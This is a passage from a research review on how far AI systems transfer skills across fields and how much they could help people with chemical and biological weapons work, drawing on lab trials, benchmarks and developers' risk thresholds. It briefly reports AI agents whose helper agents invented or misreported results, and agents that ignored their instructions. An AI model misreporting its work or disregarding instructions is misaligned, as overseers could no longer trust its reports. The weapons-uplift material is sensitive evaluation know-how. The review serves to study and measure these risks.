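| Problem | People, no hint | People, hint | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-4, hint |
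|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 6% | 9% | 1 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |
| Personnel | 20% | 37% | 14 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |

The figures for people are the share who solved the problem, while those for GPT-4 are the number of runs that used the analogy. On the factory problem, GPT-4 showed a more extreme form of the students' weakness: it could always use the story when prompted but almost never did so unprompted. It showed almost none of this weakness on the personnel problem. Fifteen runs of one old model on two problems can't show which result is typical.

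Newer models are much better at recognising a shared structure when they are given the candidates. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) gave models a short story and asked them to rank 20 others by how closely their underlying structure matched it. For example, a story about a business owner who is glad of her early struggles matches one about a village presenter whom setbacks made stronger. Some of the 20 resembled the original only on the surface.

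GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked a true match above a false one about 89 percent of the time, while two small Llama models did so 45 and 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. This gap between models may explain the results of earlier studies described in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026), in which models did as well as people on analogies between similar stories but often did worse than chance on distant ones.

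Models may depend less on surface features than people do. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) collected 1,400 ideas that people and models produced by borrowing from another field. The models mostly borrowed a mechanism or an organising principle, while people mostly borrowed a look or a physical feature. However, one author scored all the ideas by hand.

None of these results shows that a model will think of the right analogy unprompted during a research project. But a missing hint is a smaller obstacle for a model than for a person, because a developer can put a hint in every prompt. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) does roughly this by asking a model for analogies from other fields and then using them to search for solutions to a research problem.

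### Does training in mathematics help with science?

Lessons in chess do not make children better at other subjects. To run the equivalent experiment on a language model, researchers test a pretrained model on other subjects before and after training it further on mathematics alone. Two methods of further training are common. *Training on worked answers* uses full solutions, usually written by a stronger model, while *reinforcement learning* uses the model's own scored attempts.

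Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared reinforcement learning with training on worked answers, using Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Its score on GPQA, the graduate science test, rose from 42.6 to 57.7 percent with reinforcement learning and to 55.9 percent with worked answers. Reinforcement learning also raised its programming score from 30 to 41 percent, while worked answers lowered it to 22 percent. Worked answers cut its score for following instructions from 69 to 42 percent, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

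Huan and colleagues concluded that what a model learns from reinforcement learning carries over to other subjects, while training on worked answers often makes it lose general abilities. Later studies confirm that training on mathematics can improve science scores but dispute the contrast between the two methods. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same mathematics problems with the same Qwen model and with Google's Gemma 3. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained on worked answers for longer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning on a smaller Qwen model. The table gives the GPQA scores, in percent.

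| Study | Model | Before | After worked answers in mathematics | After reinforcement learning in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 44.1 | 63.3 | – |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 48.5 | – |
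| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 10.7 | – | 19.6 |

Most of the Qwen models gained substantially, while Gemma got slightly worse. The version of GPQA in most of these studies has only 198 questions, so a five-point difference is about ten questions, and Gemma's small loss under reinforcement learning could be due to chance. The model scored 63.3 percent after going through the worked answers eight times, but only 46.8 percent in a similar run that went through them once. Ren and colleagues found that scores outside mathematics often fell at first and then recovered, so in a study that stops early, the dip can look like a lack of transfer.

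Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another unfair comparison. Studies typically give reinforcement learning eight attempts at each question but supervised fine-tuning only one worked answer. When both methods got about the same number of solutions, supervised fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning on subjects outside mathematics, and better when its worked answers came from a good mixture of sources.

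### What the gains consist of

Part of the gain comes from learning to give answers in a form that the test accepts, which has little to do with reasoning or science. Pretrained models often fail to do this before a second stage of training. Yang and colleagues' model started at about 10 percent on GPQA, where blind guessing gives 25 percent, so many of its responses must have contained no usable answer. After training in mathematics, it still scored below 25 percent.

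In an even clearer case, Hou and colleagues' model scored 9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, before training, 46 after reinforcement learning and 1 after training on worked answers from a stronger model. Its knowledge can hardly have changed that much. On a planning test, Huan and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B at 10.7 percent before training, while Cheng and colleagues measured it at 54.3. Both groups got about 66 after reinforcement learning, so the gain was either 55 points or 12, depending on how the researchers ran the test before training.

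Some of the gain seems to come from general reasoning habits. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on long worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game, and its GPQA score rose from 44 to 53 percent. The game contains no chemistry or biology, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps to check its steps and abandon dead ends. Training on real mathematics problems with the long reasoning removed raised the score only to 48 percent.

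This is much more transfer than children get from chess, but the comparison is not quite fair. A child who takes chess lessons has already been to school, whereas the Qwen models had only just finished pretraining and were learning to work through questions for the first time. Gemma had already been through a second stage of training, and it gained nothing on GPQA. This is weak evidence on its own, because Gemma also differs from Qwen in other ways and its worked answers came from a Qwen model, but it suggests that a finished commercial system would gain less from extra mathematics than the Qwen models did.

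Cheng and colleagues also studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of method. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and had another model sort the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the untrained model used three methods, while the trained model used the same one all 16 times. Across all questions, about 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question.

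Training in mathematics seems mostly to make a model favour some of the methods it already has. This helps on problems where those methods work and hurts where they don't, much as chess masters missed a shorter checkmate because they saw a familiar one. Nothing in these experiments suggests that mathematics training teaches a model facts about another science.

### A transfer percentage for a language model

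Yang and colleagues trained copies of the same model on mathematics, science, logic problems or other puzzles, and tested each copy on all four. The formula from the typists' experiment therefore applies, with the pretrained model as the baseline. Training in mathematics raised the GPQA score by 8.95 points and training in science raised it by 27.28, so transfer from mathematics to science was 33 percent. The table gives the same calculation for the other subjects.

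| Trained on | Transfer to mathematics | Transfer to science | Transfer to logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100% | 33% | 12% |
| Science | 81% | 100% | 5% |
| Logic | 94% | 49% | 100% |
| Other puzzles | 71% | 68% | 17% |

Almost any training improved the model's mathematics, but almost nothing except practice in logic improved its logic. Training in science helped with mathematics more than the reverse, whereas in people, learning algebra helped with physics far more than learning physics helped with algebra. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which any later training could bring out. Training on puzzles also improved science more than training on mathematics did, which fits the idea that part of the gain is learning how to answer test questions.

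Later training can also undo earlier training. A model that learned science and then mathematics scored 25 percent on GPQA, compared with 38 percent for one that learned only science. Learning mathematics before science raised the score to 41 percent. A model trained on a mix of mathematics, science and logic did about as well in each as a specialist model, or better.

Results from other experiments are just as mixed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning in mathematics barely improved programming and science scores, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) found that a model trained to use computer code on mathematics problems also improved in physics and biology. All these models are small compared with leading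 systems. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models gained more, so transfer could be larger in leading systems, but people outside the companies that build them can't easily check this.

### Research that worked but was not worth doing

Answering exam questions is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions of research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have seen the answers. They then asked each paper's authors to grade the results. An *agent* here is a language model that can run programs, search the web and work for days without instructions.

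There were two questions about AI, one on the personalities that a language model can take on and the other on how to detect that the data in a table has changed since a model learned from it. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for computing. Before seeing the results, twelve of the collaborators estimated the chance that an agent would write an acceptable paper, and their median estimate was 30 percent.

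The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The humans intervened mainly to fix a software bug and extend the deadline. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own, but they rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called the experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand".

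The agents tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for weaker ones. One planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after five. The other abandoned six approaches in 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time arguing that no good solution existed. An author called this conclusion "a huge leap", since the agent had tried only a few possibilities. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

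The agents sent their drafts to a copy of the model acting as a reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the same faults as the human authors. But it listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

Like the outsiders in Schraagen's study of soft drinks, the agents could spot a problem in their design without knowing what to do about it. However, the outsiders' experiments were logical but unlikely to work in practice, whereas the agents' experiments ran properly but did not settle anything of interest. A specialist would have avoided both faults by knowing which methods are practical and which results would convince others in the field.

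The study covered only two projects, and Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not just report failure. The study also has no human comparison, and a capable scientist from another field might do badly in six days too. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar faults, so the result probably does not depend on one model.

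Agents do better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat expert humans at making small language models train faster and at using a weak model to train a stronger one. In those tasks an agent can see at once from the score whether a change helped, so it needs less judgement.

Some AI-written papers have also passed human review, though the checking was light. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold before its makers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that a major conference accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Reviewers at such conferences often disagree. When one large AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, its organisers found that about half of the accepted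 papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A company can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

### Learning on the job, physical skill and colleagues

Human outsiders improve with time, as Delbrück did. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can learn on the job only by keeping notes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write down lessons from a complex board game but played no better after 30 games. In the research projects, the agents also gradually stopped following their instructions, running over the page limit and ignoring the rules on how long to explore.

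Developers can retrain a model, however, which can be much faster than human learning. Yang and colleagues trained their small model on 5,000 practice problems, which raised its score on their logic test from 21 to 98 percent. Every copy of a retrained model has the new skill, while each scientist has to learn it separately. But this kind of training needs many problems with answers that a program can check, and open research questions don't have such answers.

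A language model lacks physical skill because it only produces text. It can describe how a dough should feel but can't feel it, and broad reading can't supply the tacit knowledge a technician gains from years at a bench. The model needs a person or a robot to do laboratory work, so what it can achieve depends partly on how much skill its instructions can supply. Laboratory trials with novices try to measure this.

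An AI agent can easily form a team by starting other agents and dividing the work among them. In the two research projects, helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. But copies of the same model were trained on the same data and probably have the same gaps. A team of different models, or of models and people, might gain more from working together, as the laboratory whose members had different training did in Dunbar's study.

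### Human causes and AI systems

| Human finding | Cause | Does the cause hold for AI systems? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists know little outside their field | Too few years to study everything | Mostly not, except where people have written little | Strong for exam knowledge |
| Skill drops when a familiar problem changes | Patterns tied to their material | Partly, and less in models that reason at length | Moderate, with small tests of older models and no human comparison |
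| People overlook useful analogies | Memory responds to surface features | Leading models recognise shared structure well, but may not recall it unprompted | Weak for unprompted recall |
| Training in one subject rarely helps with distant ones | Tasks share few parts | Partly, since mathematics often raises science scores in pretrained models | Moderate, but the studies conflict and test format explains some gains |
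| Outsiders plan logical studies that specialists reject | Missing practical judgement | Yes in open-ended research, much less where a program can score the result | Weak to moderate, from two projects and one repeat |
| Newcomers catch up over years | Learning on the job | Agents learn little from notes, but developers can retrain them quickly | Weak for notes, moderate for retraining |
| Laboratory skill takes practice | Tacit and physical knowledge | Yes, because models need a person or a robot to act | Follows from how the models work, with little direct testing |
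| Mixed teams solve problems that specialists can't | Members know different things | Agents work in teams, but copies probably share the same gaps | Weak |

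## What the evidence predicts about AI research skill and weapons work

General research skill should help with some parts of specialist weapons work much more than with others. The work requires factual knowledge, planning, troubleshooting, hands-on skill and an organisation that can operate in secret. A capable scientist from another field has only some of these, and an AI system has a different mix. Most of the measurements come from biology.

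Researchers usually measure *uplift*, or how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than without one. The comparison group normally has internet access, since people without an AI system could still search the web.

### Facts

A generalist lacks a new field's facts and finds them slowly, as scientists' low GPQA scores outside their own fields showed. AI systems have almost the opposite profile. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI systems on biology, wrote 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the OpenAI model scored 68 percent on them in June 2026, about nine points more than its predecessor and more than any specialist who took the test.

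Having to learn the published facts is therefore a much weaker barrier than it used to be for anyone whose AI system will supply them, though many systems will refuse. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk requests and answered 99 percent of harmless ones. Governments have also kept secret much of what their weapons programmes learned, so developers can't train systems on it.

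### Plans

The Livermore physicists had years and produced a credible design on paper. Schraagen's outsiders had only minutes, and their designs were logical but impractical. The evidence from humans therefore predicts that a generalist's plan will look sensible but contain practical mistakes.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of AI help with planning. The team, from Amazon and a consultancy, recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training and gave them fictional scenarios in one of four areas (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). One group planned with only the internet, and another with both the internet and an AI model. A third planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Specialists then scored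 the plans without knowing who had used the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Specialists also judged whether the model's instruction was as good as an expert teacher's.

| Area | Instruction rated as expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
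| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model's instruction was about equally good in the chemical and radiological areas, but the researchers confirmed uplift only in the radiological one. Uplift depends on both what the model knows and what people could have found without it, so even an accurate measure of the model's knowledge can mispredict uplift. Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks can't predict these differences and that evaluators must test each area separately.

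That conclusion is sensible, but the four areas differed in more than the model's knowledge. Nuclear participants needed no scientific background, and their scenario was about smuggling, while the others were about production. Each group had only about 45 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The scores are also specialists' opinions of plans that nobody carried out. Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters before release, and reports that it no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

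Earlier evidence was even weaker. Gupta and colleagues describe a study by RAND, an American research institute, that compared 15 teams planning with and without the AI models of summer 2023 and found no significant difference.

### Troubleshooting

Doctors' uneven performance from case to case suggests that a generalist will be unreliable at working out why an experiment failed, because finding the right explanation usually depends on having seen a similar problem before.

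SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures this skill with 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, many with images. SecureBio left out openly hazardous material. Virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The best model at the time scored 43.8 percent. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that this model, OpenAI's o3, did better than 94 percent of the virologists.

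| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists in their own specialties | 22% |
| Novices with AI models | 28% |
| o3, 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | about 54% |

The novices' score comes from a study by the company Scale AI, described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The article gives scores of 55 to 61 percent for the latest models in May 2026, although SecureBio's highest score a month earlier was 52 percent. These scores may come from different versions of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for instance, uses only the questions without images, on which specialists scored 21.1 percent.

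The scoring makes the gap between specialists and models look larger than it is. Each question presents several statements, and a person or model must pick out all the correct ones to get the mark. If there are five statements and someone judges each correctly 74 percent of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or 22 percent. At 88 percent per statement, it is 53 percent. So a rise from 22 to 53 percent on the test could reflect a rise from 74 to 88 percent in accuracy per statement. That is still a large improvement, since it more than halves the errors.

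Written questions also skip the first steps of solving a problem at the bench, because a virologist has already noticed that something went wrong, decided which observations matter and described them in the right terms. A novice has to do all this before an AI system can help, and may not notice the problem at all. This probably explains part of the gap between novices with AI models and the models on their own, though some of the gap may come from newer models. The Beam report points out that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

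### Hands-on work

Research training transfers poorly to hands-on laboratory work. Experienced physicists failed to build a laser from published descriptions, and students who understood a programming language's concepts still wrote code slowly. A generalist would probably need months or years of practice, preferably alongside someone who already has the skill.

Few studies have tested how much AI systems shorten this. According to Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants or were brief. In the summer of 2025, they ran a much larger trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters.

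The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety and how to use AI models, but no laboratory technique, and gave them goals without instructions. The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group had made each sample.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
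| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Outside forecast for the core sequence | 12% | 27% |
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core sequence | 18.8% | 40.4% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, and both groups did much worse than expected. The difference between the groups in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

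Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They put the probability that it helped at all at about 86 percent.

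People with AI access were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate successes would be, because anyone who reached a late stage had also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead shows up again at later stages. The trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The results make a dramatic benefit from these models unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

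The participants' behaviour suggests why the models helped so little. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like.

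The trial also left out much of the real work, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they could not study at home or ask another person for help, so the trial may understate what a determined novice could achieve with more time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

### Does missing laboratory skill still protect the public?

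Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose history of five weapons programmes emphasised skill and organisation, thinks skill remains the main barrier. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s. Its staff included leading virologists from the local university, and weapons scientists from another facility trained them, but they took about five years to learn the work. American veterans, who started with no weapons experience, told her they had needed about two decades.

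She also says that skill with one organism helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches has to start over. Other evidence on transfer suggests that this is too strong. Typists who changed between similar text editors kept nearly all their skill, and chess players outside their favourite openings lost only part of theirs. Someone who can keep cultures uncontaminated presumably keeps that skill when the organism changes. But a project could still fail for lack of the skills that don't carry over.

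In one interview, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could do what he had done, and he said at first that it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the whole process, and at each stage he mentioned something else they would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind. Experts overlook skills that have become automatic, which is a reason to distrust their quick assurances that a task is simple. However, her questions may have led him towards her own view.

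Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse. They and their colleagues at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The failure of Aum Shinrikyo, the one terrorist group among the five programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied, counts against this view, although haste and fear of its leader may explain the failure just as well as a lack of skill. Hong's trial gives the view some support, because more than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells within eight weeks, and growing cells is a standard example of a skill that people learn from a mentor.

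A second argument from SecureBio is that the novices failed partly because the models often gave them incorrect advice, not only because they lacked hand skills. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) bases this on an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models, and also reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with a difficult stage of laboratory work on a virus.

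Developers can correct wrong advice much faster than people can acquire hand skills. But better advice in a transcript doesn't prove that a novice would have followed it successfully. A repeat of the trial with current models should show a large benefit if wrong advice was the main obstacle, but the benefit should stay small if the main obstacle was technique.

Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives a more general reason for scepticism. A project succeeds only if every step does, so seven steps with a 50 percent chance each have a combined chance of less than 1 percent. She argues that AI models help mostly with planning, so the overall odds stay very low.

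Her arithmetic is right, but it also shows how much improvement at several steps could matter. If help raised three of the seven chances to 90 percent, the combined chance would rise from 0.8 percent to 4.6 percent, which is still low but nearly six times as high. Real steps also differ from independent coin tosses, because people can repeat a failed step and someone who is good at one is probably better than average at the next.

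The old sceptical argument that models only repeat what a search engine can find also looks weaker now. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that getting a complete answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. The scientists' poor scores on GPQA, even with full web access, are good evidence for his view.

### Working in secret

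Past weapons programmes needed people to share skills, admit mistakes and stay together for years, and secrecy made all of this harder. Research skill does little to solve these problems. The human evidence predicts that a brilliant generalist running a secret project will have much the same trouble as anyone else.

Nobody has directly measured whether AI systems change this. Gupta and colleagues had specialists in terrorism and security score the non-scientific side of each plan. For chemical plans, revising with the model improved the non-scientific side but not the science, and the improvement did not meet their full standard for uplift. Writing a better plan for an organisation is also very different from running the organisation.

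An AI system could make a weapons project easier to keep secret by replacing some of the specialists a group would otherwise recruit, since a specialist might refuse or report the project. But a company that provides a model over the internet can monitor its use and see part of the group's work. A group can avoid that risk by running a model on its own computers.

### Help for novices, help for experts, and AI acting alone

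Much of the public argument concerns novices, but the 2026 review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. The studies of scientists outside their fields suggest the same. A task expert lacks mainly the facts of the new field, which models supply best. A chemist or physician working just outside her specialty may therefore gain more than either a beginner or a specialist who already knows the facts.

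Some evidence supports this, though none of it comes from a laboratory trial. In the review, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet, a far bigger effect than Hong and colleagues found at the bench. For experts, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a developer's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a written exercise with 33 biologists. Those with AI access earned 64 percent of the marks, compared with 37 percent for those with only the internet, but none of their plans was fully workable. SecureBio's specialists also found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, although a person still had to make up for its limited judgement.

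The review reports that AI agents, which are systems that act alone, beat the median expert at two computer tasks, designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots. But an agent needs people or machines to do physical work, and the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues followed suggest that it would also choose its experiments badly. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project or created a dangerous organism in unsupervised experiments.

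### Why developers separate known weapons from new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones that could do far more damage. The two kinds of weapon take different skills to make. People copying a known weapon can rely on it working, and much of what they need is information that others already have. Inventing a new one takes open-ended research, where there is no answer to look up and it is hard to tell promising ideas from bad ones. Models are much better at recalling information than at judging ideas, so a single threshold would be too strict for one task or too lax for the other.

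In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the higher CB-2 threshold. Tests with experts can inform such a conclusion but can't settle it, because nobody can safely check whether a new weapon would work.

OpenAI draws a similar line between its High level, which covers meaningful help that lets novices create known threats, and its Critical level, which includes help that lets experts create dangerous new ones. In 2025 it began treating some of its models as High in biology as a precaution, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that they had reached that level. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year because the companies could no longer rule out that their models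 would help people with little scientific background.

"We can't rule it out" is a much weaker statement than "the model can do it". A company might say the first because the model is dangerous or because its tests can't show whether it is. Both reasons applied to some degree, since models had begun to beat specialists on written tests but nobody had run a large laboratory trial. Taking precautions on the weaker statement is reasonable when needless restrictions would inconvenience some biologists and missing a real danger could kill many people. But people sometimes wrongly cite a precautionary classification as evidence that a novice with the model would succeed.

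### How to test whether harmless scores predict hazardous ones

If an AI system's score on ordinary science reliably predicted its ability in hazardous science, evaluators could run fewer dangerous tests and notice problems earlier. Checking this requires two tests that match in format and difficulty and differ mainly in subject. SecureBio has a pair that comes close. One covers standard methods for any molecular biology laboratory, and the other covers laboratory work on human pathogens that specialists consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2 percent on the first and 64.7 percent on the second, outscoring every specialist on both.

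The higher score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better at the hazardous subject, because the second set of questions may be easier. To compare the difficulty of the two tests, evaluators would need the same specialists, or the same range of models, to take both. They would also need models that don't refuse. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the first test and over 90 percent of the second, and its score on the questions it answered is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest.

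The comparison should include only leading models, because a sample that runs from very weak to very strong systems will show a high correlation almost whatever the tests measure. But there are few leading models, so the estimate would be imprecise. If the correlation among 12 of them were 0.5, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8. Adding several versions of one model would do little to narrow it, since they are likely to share strengths and gaps.

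It would be more useful to report how far each prediction misses. Evaluators could publish a predicted score on the hazardous test before testing each new model, then compare it with the actual score. For example, if models usually score five points lower on the hazardous test than on the harmless one, the prediction would be the new model's harmless score minus five.

| Model | Harmless test | Predicted hazardous score | Actual hazardous score | Difference |
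|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 56 | +1 |
| B | 62 | 57 | 44 | −13 |
| C | 64 | 59 | 67 | +8 |

The prediction is badly wrong for two of the three models, even though the average difference is only about −1. Perhaps B's developer removed hazardous texts from the training data, while C's developer bought many practice problems in a neighbouring subject. C's error is the dangerous one, because an official who saw only the harmless score would underestimate the model. Evaluators should therefore report the difference for every model, and repeat both tests with new questions to separate a real strength in the subject from luck.

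Even a perfect prediction of a model's scores on hazardous tests would not show what people can do with the model. Measuring that requires trials like Hong's, with harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and with trained scientists from other fields and specialists as well as novices. Different groups should use models with different scores on the harmless test, to show whether a higher score brings more uplift. Each type of participant also needs a control group that uses only the internet.

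Such trials would have to be large. If 6.6 percent of people complete a sequence of tasks with the internet alone, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model doubles this rate. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Trials of easier tasks could be smaller, because more people would finish them. About 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference like the one in growing cells.

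Trials are also slow. Hong's participants started in June 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Researchers can't run a trial for every model, but a few good trials could show how much uplift to expect from a given score on a harmless test. Evaluators could then use the test for models released between trials, and run a new trial whenever the results of the paired tests began to diverge.
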